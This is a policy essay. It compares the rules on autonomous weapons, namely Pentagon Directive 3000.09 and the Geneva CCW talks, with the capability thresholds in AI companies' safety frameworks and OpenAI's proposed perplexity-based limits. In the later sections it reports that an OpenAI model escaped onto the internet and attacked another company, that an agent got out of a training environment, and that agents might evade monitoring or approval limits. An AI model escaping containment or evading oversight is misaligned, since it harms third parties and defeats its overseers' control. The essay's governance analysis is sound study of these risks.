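Specialists noticed the growth of autonomy in weapons long before diplomats discussed it, and some specialists asked for limits. Many of the rules that governments later considered were for machines nobody had built yet. This focus on future machines did little to limit existing weapons, although it was probably not the main reason more than twelve years of international talks have produced no treaty.

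### Who noticed, and when

| Date | Who noticed | What worried them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | US Congress | Planned missile defences that might fire by themselves | Required an "affirmative human decision" |
| 1988 | US Navy | The *Vincennes* crew's mistakes with Aegis | Began seven years of research and redesigned parts of the display |
| 1992 | John Hawley | Reliance on Patriot's automatic mode | Warned Army developers, who did not act |
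| By 2007 | Pentagon leaders | Unintended attacks by LOCAAS | Never fielded it |
| 2009 | American weapon designers | The lack of limits on new weapons | Asked the Pentagon for some |
| 2012 | Pentagon | Failures that lead to unintended attacks | Issued Directive 3000.09 |
| 2012–13 | Human Rights Watch and other groups | Future weapons outside human control | Called for a ban in advance |
| 2014 | CCW states | Emerging autonomous weapons | Began talks |

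The 1987 law was an early rule for future systems. It applied to defences that would destroy ballistic missiles soon after launch, which were planned as part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative but had not been built. It did not apply to Phalanx, which was already in service.

The Navy, Hawley and the critics of LOCAAS each dealt with a single weapon. In 2009, the designers asked more broadly what the Pentagon would accept in any new weapon. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the answer, a directive dated 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity*, the report that brought the subject to wide public attention, only two days earlier, so the campaign against these weapons can't have prompted the directive.

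Specialists noticed the small steps toward autonomy in weapons, and the Navy and the Pentagon sometimes acted on what they learned. This contradicts the simplest version of the small-steps view, in which nobody notices. But most of the specialists' discussions took place inside the armed forces, and the public debate that followed was mainly about future weapons.

### Definitions that put the problem in the future

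Britain's 2017 doctrine classed a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent". The international relations scholar Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, told a House of Lords inquiry that this definition seemed to cover only weapons run by highly sophisticated AI that might emerge one day. The Ministry of Defence could therefore assure the public that Britain had no autonomous weapons. Yet Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile would probably count as autonomous under the American definition when it chose its own targets.

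Enemark urged Britain to move closer to the definitions used by the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Lords committee recommended in December 2023 that the government adopt a workable definition, but the government declined to adopt any official one. Without a definition, Parliament has no clear way to check the ministry's assurance.

China gave a similarly narrow definition in a position paper for the 2018 CCW talks, listing five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: they would be lethal, would work without human control through the whole task, could not be stopped once started, would kill regardless of circumstances, and would learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. That year China also announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would have prevented almost nothing that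 China was likely to do, because few commanders would want a weapon that attacked indiscriminately and could not be stopped.

Russia argued in a 2017 paper that the main problem with the talks on autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples. That year, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) observed that the talks did not cover systems that armed forces had deployed long before.

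The US Congressional Research Service also kept describing lethal autonomous weapons as something still to come. Its *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) predicted that they "may soon make their appearance". Its regular briefing on American policy then became steadily less definite about whether the United States had any. The *Defense Primer* (2023) states that the country "does not currently have" such weapons, the *Defense Primer* (2025) that it "is not known to" have them, and the *Defense Primer* (2026) only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether it has developed any. All three editions describe the weapons as "not yet in widespread development".

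The changes could reflect new information or just more careful drafting. The briefing treats weapons with a person on the loop as a separate category, so Phalanx does not contradict it. But readers who saw the same phrase about development in 2023 and 2026 would not learn how much had changed in Ukraine between those years.

Definitions like these let governments support restraint without giving anything up, because none of their own weapons met the definition. They also spared governments from explaining publicly how much time their air-defence crews really had to think. Similarly, Enemark notes that people sometimes defend a weapon by saying it is not "fully autonomous". He objects that a machine can take over enough functions to make human control unacceptably weak without taking over all of them.

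Campaigners had different reasons for focusing on future weapons. A ban in advance seemed more achievable, since no army would have to scrap weapons it had already paid for. By accepting Phalanx and Iron Dome, the campaign also avoided opposing systems that protect sailors and towns, and could seek support from countries that relied on automated missile defences. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 organisations that have called for a "preemptive" ban.

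The disadvantage for campaigners was that the systems with the longest record received the least attention. Bode and Watts cite a count of at least 89 armed forces that use air-defence systems. They want states to disclose and examine how crews use these systems now, which would amount to a rule about present practice. Yet they too call their conditions for human control a "technological Rubicon" that nobody should cross, even though they argue that some systems in service already fail to meet them.

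### Directive 3000.09 and its revisions

The Pentagon issued its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons without waiting for a machine that could understand intent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive aimed to reduce failures that could cause unintended attacks. The causes it listed included human error, lost communications, software mistakes and enemy cyberattacks. All of these can affect simple weapons as well as advanced ones.

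The Congressional Research Service explains that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies between weapons and situations. A person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand, but must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

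The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires new senior approval for modified versions of weapons that have already been through the process. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, engineers must test it again. If a company changed the software of an approved radar-hunting drone so that it also attacked lorries, senior officials would have to consider the new version, even though the aircraft looked the same.

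Some important weapons and decisions still do not go through senior review. The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not have covered CAPTOR, which attacked submarines without human approval. Many supervised defences are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases. The process also focuses on the weapon and its intended use, so it might not have stopped the Army from relying on Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, when only the crews' orders changed.

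Officials reconsidered the directive because it was ten years old, not because a particular weapon forced them to. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that in 2022 Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, pointed to the department's rules on reviewing old directives. A fixed review date has an advantage over a capability threshold here, because officials have to look at the rule even if nobody has noticed a change in capability.

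The Pentagon issued the revised directive in January 2023. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the core stayed the same, and the department cited new technology, its own reorganisation and a changed security environment as reasons for the update. One addition was a working group that developers could ask whether a weapon needed senior review, which they might otherwise misjudge.

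Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused to discuss reviews of particular weapons. Congress has since required the defence secretary to report any change to the directive, with reasons, to the defence committees within 30 days. A later law requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. Another requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. These duties should help legislators notice gradual changes, though the public may see little of what Congress receives.

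### The update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. He also complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A person on the loop could satisfy that requirement without approving any attack.

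The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published an update. The 2023 version therefore remains the latest public one, and nobody outside the government can say what the revision will change. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the related guidance. The Pentagon has moved faster on its new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Vincent, the memo of 30 November set 4 December as the date for sending guidance to the armed forces and instructing them on careers in robotics.

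CSIS praises the yearly review and writes that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. This slightly overstates the change, since the directive's age had already forced a review in 2022. A yearly cycle suits the technology much better, because between the directive's first and second versions AI went from being of little use in weapons to recognising targets at the front in Ukraine.

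Some members of Congress were more worried about the speed of the revision. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a rapid revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

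In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official responded to such concerns by saying that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop". If being in the loop means approving each attack, the official was wrong, because the directive expressly allows weapons that need no further human input once activated. The official may have meant only that a person decides to use the weapon, but that doesn't give the person a chance to reject a bad target.

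CSIS wants the new version to cover targeting software as well as the weapons it controls, which would close a gap. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so a developer could argue that targeting software needs no review because it carries no explosives. If such software assigned targets to hundreds of drones by itself, officials might review each model of drone without reviewing the program that selected their targets.

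How far the wider definition should reach is less clear. CSIS's proposed wording would not cover Maven or Lavender as long as people approved the targets. But CSIS writes that the directive would then apply to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, this could include a program that ranks intelligence reports or sends ammunition to the right unit.

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The American definition already depends on who selects the target, not on the type of machine, and the CCW's expert group has settled on largely similar wording. The Pentagon could specify that a weapon system includes any software that controls munitions. This would cover the most dangerous programs without reopening a debate that took diplomats years.

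A wide definition could also overload the people who enforce it. If it covered 50 programs, and each changed enough to need senior approval four times a year, officials would have 200 extra cases a year, or nearly four a week. They might start approving them without much thought, as people do when an AI agent keeps asking for permission. The smaller amendment therefore looks better, provided Congress separately asks how operators use software that only recommends targets. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* argues that no definition will be enough and that engineers should build human control into the machines.

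### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The CCW restricts particular kinds of conventional weapons through separate agreements called protocols. Its members began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014 and moved them to a formal expert group in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which created no new legal duties. Two of these are that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

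Enemark complained that arguments about the meaning of autonomy often displaced discussion of which weapons to permit. A review conference in 2021 failed to start negotiations. In 2023 states asked the expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

Support for binding rules grew outside Geneva. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, voted 152 to 4 to request a report on autonomous weapons from the Secretary-General. He had already called for a treaty by 2026. The Red Cross and the pope have also called for binding rules.

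The expert group adopted its final report in September 2026. By then, the United States and Russia had weakened it considerably, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Shortly before the review conference in November, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether the conference would be another missed opportunity.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. But a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members.

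Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was scaled back. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had returned as an alternative to "negotiate". That wording would have left states with much the same task as before. Other wording suggested that the new instrument would mostly clarify existing law.

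On Friday afternoon delegates saw a plan for a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then accepted a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text called only for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

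The states agreed to work on an international instrument over the next two years but left open whether it would be binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could regulate. If states follow that plan, they will have to discuss weapons they already own, but any one state can still prevent an agreement.

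Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no authority from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States also opposed binding rules, as did Israel, according to Reuters. American officials have long argued that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have also warned that the United States might have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In 2023 the State Department issued a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. The United States therefore accepts some international standards but wants to remain free to change its own practice.

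### How much of the delay came from waiting

The consensus rule is an obvious alternative explanation, because it can block even a very popular proposal. If each of the 128 members had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 128). Real governments influence one another, so this figure is only illustrative.

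Landmines and cluster munitions are a useful comparison because armies had already used both for decades. The CCW restricted anti-personnel mines in 1996 but did not ban them, so a group of governments agreed a ban outside it, in Ottawa in 1997. Another group banned cluster munitions in 2008, and the CCW's attempt at weaker rules collapsed in 2011. In both cases, the need for consensus and military interest in the weapons were enough to block a ban in the CCW, without any argument about future technology.

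CCW members have also succeeded with a rule made in advance. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used them widely in war. Few armed forces depended on such weapons, and engineers could tell whether they were designing one. Testing whether a machine understands a commander's intent is much harder. An early rule can work if it takes effect at once and describes something people can check. British doctrine and China's list of characteristics would have postponed action until a machine passed a test that nobody had devised.

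Russia's behaviour is the best evidence that the future threshold did not decide the outcome in 2026. In 2017 Russia had complained about the lack of working examples. By 2026 it had very probably used drones that chose their own targets, and a deputy defence minister had publicly promoted the technology, but Russia still refused to negotiate. Disagreement about the definition had also narrowed by then, so a better definition alone would probably not have produced a treaty that week.

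The United States has used a broad definition of autonomous weapons since 2012 but has still resisted a treaty. Its officials could acknowledge existing autonomous weapons and regulate them at home while opposing international limits.

The focus on the future probably mattered more in the earlier years. It gave reluctant governments a respectable reason to wait and took up meetings with a question that could not be settled. It also kept air-defence crews, whose experience provided much of the available evidence about human control, largely out of the discussion. But many countries own air-defence systems, so starting with proposals to restrict existing weapons might have created more opponents in a forum where one country can block an agreement.

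States could have made more progress on existing systems by acting separately, because a military can change its own procedures without the agreement of 127 other governments. In 2003, for example, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its permission. Such measures are easier to adopt than a treaty, but they are also easier to reverse and do not bind rivals.

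Supporters of a treaty may now take their proposal outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did. They would no longer need Russia's agreement, but Russia would probably not join. Neither Russia nor the United States joined the mine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also lose members if they came to believe they needed those weapons to defend themselves.

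## Whether AI rules should wait for capability thresholds

Many AI companies have written rules for their own future models, which they could do without the mutual consent that states in Geneva needed to regulate future weapons. A typical safety framework lists dangerous abilities that no model had when the company first published it, and the safeguards a model will need once it has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies. These threshold rules could fail as some weapons rules did, if nobody examines the growth of abilities below the threshold or can tell when a model has crossed it.

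### Where the lines are

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, most likely inside an AI company. The fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI capabilities start to improve at twice the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

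Progress at twice the normal rate fits two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms triple what each unit of it can do, so the total gain is ninefold. At twice the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

For models beyond this line, Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development, search the logs for signs of trouble, and have an outside expert review its published findings. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic won't promise to meet that standard alone, because it thinks less careful rivals would then determine how fast AI advances, but it promises to delay its models as needed if it has a clear lead.

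OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development. For AI self-improvement, High means the model is roughly as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated research, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

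Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". According to the framework's previous version, the company sets a level by working out how a model could cause severe harm and listing the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. One level has been the ability to automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels in some areas, apparently for less severe risks.

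The EU's AI Act uses a simpler test, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, so nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But developers keep getting more out of the same computing power. If better algorithms tripled efficiency every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in just over two years.

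机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of these models were the most capable of their time. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level could already miss some of the best models in the world. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of them.

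### The case for waiting

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) for rules that apply once a model reaches a capability threshold. Under such a rule, a developer whose model gains a particular dangerous ability must have particular safeguards in place, or delay the model until they are ready.

Commitments of this kind spare harmless systems from safeguards they don't need, such as protecting a shop's invoice-sorting program against foreign spies. OpenAI's leaders warned in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) against applying similar standards to technology far below the level that worried them. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company argued that almost all uses of current technology should face minimal extra regulation. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but regulators have limited time, and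 reviewing invoice software would leave them less of it for dangerous models.

If-then commitments also make agreement easier. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years and someone who expects it in 20 can sign the same commitment, because the second person expects no burden from it for a long time. It helps to seek agreement before anyone has a product to lose, as states did when they banned blinding lasers.

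A threshold set in advance can also give people a reason to act on a warning. When John Hawley warned Army developers about Patriot in 1992, nobody had a duty to respond. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models were dangerously good at hacking. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and announced this within a day.

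Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met before it thought any released model had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November on the decision, which Anthropic based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. An early warning ought to work this way, before a released model is judged to have the capability. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. It is unclear how far the threshold prompted the pause.

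### Uncertain tests

These warnings depend on developers being able to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic declared the threshold met almost four months late.

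A similar dispute arose in July after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet through an unknown flaw in the company's code and attacked another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another person in the article thought the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

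*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore decides alone whether its model deserves a Critical rating, even though it has the most to lose from one.

Even an honest tester faces a trade-off between missing models that have passed a threshold and triggering the rule for models that haven't. Suppose a model's true ability is 4 points above the threshold and the test has a standard error of 5 points. The model would score below the threshold about 21 per cent of the time. If the company instead applied the rule to any model that scored 10 points below the threshold or higher, it would miss this model less than 1 per cent of the time. But a model whose true ability was 8 points below the threshold would then trigger the rule about two times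 in three.

Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, requiring tests strict enough that a model which passed them could grow sixfold in scale before becoming dangerous. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict confidently enough what would happen within it. It considered the danger small because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. A margin chosen for smooth growth gives much less protection against a jump, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

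Biology may be the hardest case. The higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers new weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's perhaps few hundred leading specialists. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

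The doubt seems justified, because the team would need competent help with every stage of the work. A model that could manage all the stages but one would remain below the threshold, and a single improvement could put the next model above it. Developers would get more warning if they reported progress on each stage separately instead of publishing one overall verdict.

### Thresholds that move

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the research threshold changed several times. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels, the lower being the ability to automate entry-level research. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity.

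Anthropic described this as a clarification, but the two readings differ greatly. Its research staff had estimated in March that AI roughly quadrupled their output, so under the productivity reading Anthropic would already have crossed the threshold.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that had passed certain thresholds only if the matching safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, the most demanding measures have been recommendations to the industry. Anthropic has a serious reason, which is that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless rival, but that was equally true in 2023. Karnofsky's argument for early agreement is weaker if a company can relax its promise as the threshold approaches.

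OpenAI changed its levels too. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the company would no longer distinguish low from medium risk, so it now tracks growth below the High level less closely. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had also downgraded or excluded important kinds of risk.

Revision can also improve a rule, since nobody in 2023 could have written precise thresholds for abilities that nobody had seen. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement. But a company can change a threshold without any regulator's approval, just when the threshold begins to cost it money.

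### Growth below the line

Suppose a rule requires an outside review whenever a model's capability is more than 10 per cent above that of the previous release. A company makes nine releases, each 8 per cent better than the one before. None triggers a review, yet capability has almost exactly doubled (1.08⁹ ≈ 2).

With a fixed baseline, the company would compare each release with the last model that reviewers had examined. The first release would be 8 per cent above the baseline. The second would be about 17 per cent above it (1.08 × 1.08 = 1.166) and would trigger a review. That model would become the new baseline, so reviewers would see every second release, or four of the nine. The company also couldn't avoid a review by splitting one large improvement into two releases.

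Either rule needs a scale on which percentage changes are meaningful. On an index that Anthropic uses, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its o1 scores 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). That is a rise of 12 per cent. If the index added 100 points to every score, the same improvement would be 7 per cent and would not trigger review. Time horizons avoid this problem because they have a true zero.

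No capability test will detect a change in what people let the same model do. The most experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approval about twice as often as beginners do. A company could therefore stay below every threshold while its customers supervised its model less and less.

### Rules for systems already in use

Incident reporting is probably the most familiar rule based on present practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The legal duties in both places combine a threshold with a rule based on present practice, since a computing-power test helps decide which developers must report the incidents that occur.

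An incident can also prompt a company to act quickly, without first settling which capability level its model has reached. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, according to OpenAI, an agent got out of a training environment, and in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models.

Audits and reports at set dates, like the Pentagon's yearly review of its weapons directive, don't depend on anyone noticing that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic commits to a risk report every three to six months and a roughly yearly outside review of whether it has followed its procedures.

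The US government has set deadlines for AI companies that apply whatever their models can do. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The order is awkward because companies are due to hire their auditors a month before there is a common standard to audit against.

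Companies can also limit what agents may do without approval. An agent might need approval only to send a payment, delete records or change the software that monitors it. In Anthropic's data, about 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If only those actions needed approval, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would need it for about eight. At ten seconds each, a person could review eight requests in 80 seconds, compared with nearly three hours for all 1,000, and would be much more likely to read them carefully.

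Some of these rules burden harmless systems. Google can easily afford a $200,000 audit, but the same audit could ruin a company with five employees. Firms may also hide incidents if reporting them brings penalties. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by giving some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes. Auditors can also end up checking only paperwork. Anthropic's yearly review, for example, covers procedures and not outcomes.

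If the time horizon of the best agents doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples between reviews six months apart. A sudden jump in capability would be a more serious problem, because it could make the last audit irrelevant within days. Incident reports might not help, since a new ability could cause a large accident without causing a small one first. Limits on unapproved actions would still apply from the first day, but a much more capable agent might find a way around them.

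### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set it, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

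They suggested perplexity as a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put it forward eight days earlier. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If *p* is always one quarter, perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

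In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in AI depends mainly on training better predictors, and published OpenAI's figures so that others could compare. Unlike a count of computing operations, loss (a measure of prediction error) also reflects more efficient training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, it would fall by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. OpenAI would then be between four and five years ahead of its old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI measured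 the loss on only a small amount of text.

Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after the initial training on text, largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. A limit based on loss would hardly have registered this progress. This is a more extreme form of the 8 per cent problem, because the measure itself barely changed.

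Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's examples, reported by 凤凰网科技, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but different scores on the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

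Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training in ways that worsened the loss without weakening the model. The third is that limiting the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also says companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

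In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much capability growth would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download and run, capability at a fixed perplexity still rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, such a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

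Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring fits OpenAI's own condition for the first limit better than perplexity does. But more measures mean more false alarms. If each of four measures had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly indicating that a model had crossed a limit, and their errors were independent, at least one would do so about 19 per cent of the time. Companies that expected frequent false alarms would probably ask for higher limits.

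Any limit would also have to cover models before their release. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above the company's best public model.

### Designs for gradual growth and for jumps

| Rule | If capability grows gradually | If it jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Review after a set rise since the last release | Can miss all of the growth | Triggers, if tests detect the jump |
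| Review after a set rise since the last review | Triggers at intervals | Triggers, if tests detect the jump |
| Computing-power test | Covers fewer capable models as efficiency improves | Misses a jump that comes from better methods |
| Incident reporting | Can reveal problems while they are small | May begin with a disaster |
| Review at set dates | Can measure the total change | May come months too late |
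| Approval for irreversible actions | Limits damage | Limits damage unless the agent gets around it |

Rules for current practice work better than thresholds when AI capabilities grow gradually, because nobody has to identify the moment when a series of small changes became dangerous. Reviews at set dates that compare each model with a fixed baseline are especially suitable. Thresholds work better when capabilities jump, provided that developers test models before using them widely inside the company and have the safeguards ready. After a jump, there may be no time to design new safeguards, let alone agree on them.

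Since nobody knows which pattern to expect, it makes sense to compare how much harm each choice would do if it were wrong. As an invented example, suppose that threshold rules alone lead to 10 units of harm if growth is gradual and 2 if there is a jump. Present-practice rules alone lead to 3 units if growth is gradual and 8 if there is a jump. Using both leads to 4 and 3 units respectively, including the burden of the extra work.

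The two forecasters who weighted their reference classes differently put the chance of a jump at 14 and 32 per cent. For the first, expected harm is 8.9 units with thresholds alone, 3.7 with present-practice rules alone and 3.9 with both. For the second, the figures are 7.4, 4.6 and 3.7. Adding thresholds to present-practice rules therefore raises expected harm by about 0.2 units on the first forecaster's estimate and lowers it by 0.9 on the second's. Different numbers could reverse this, but combining the two designs is usually safer when each is weak where the other is strong.

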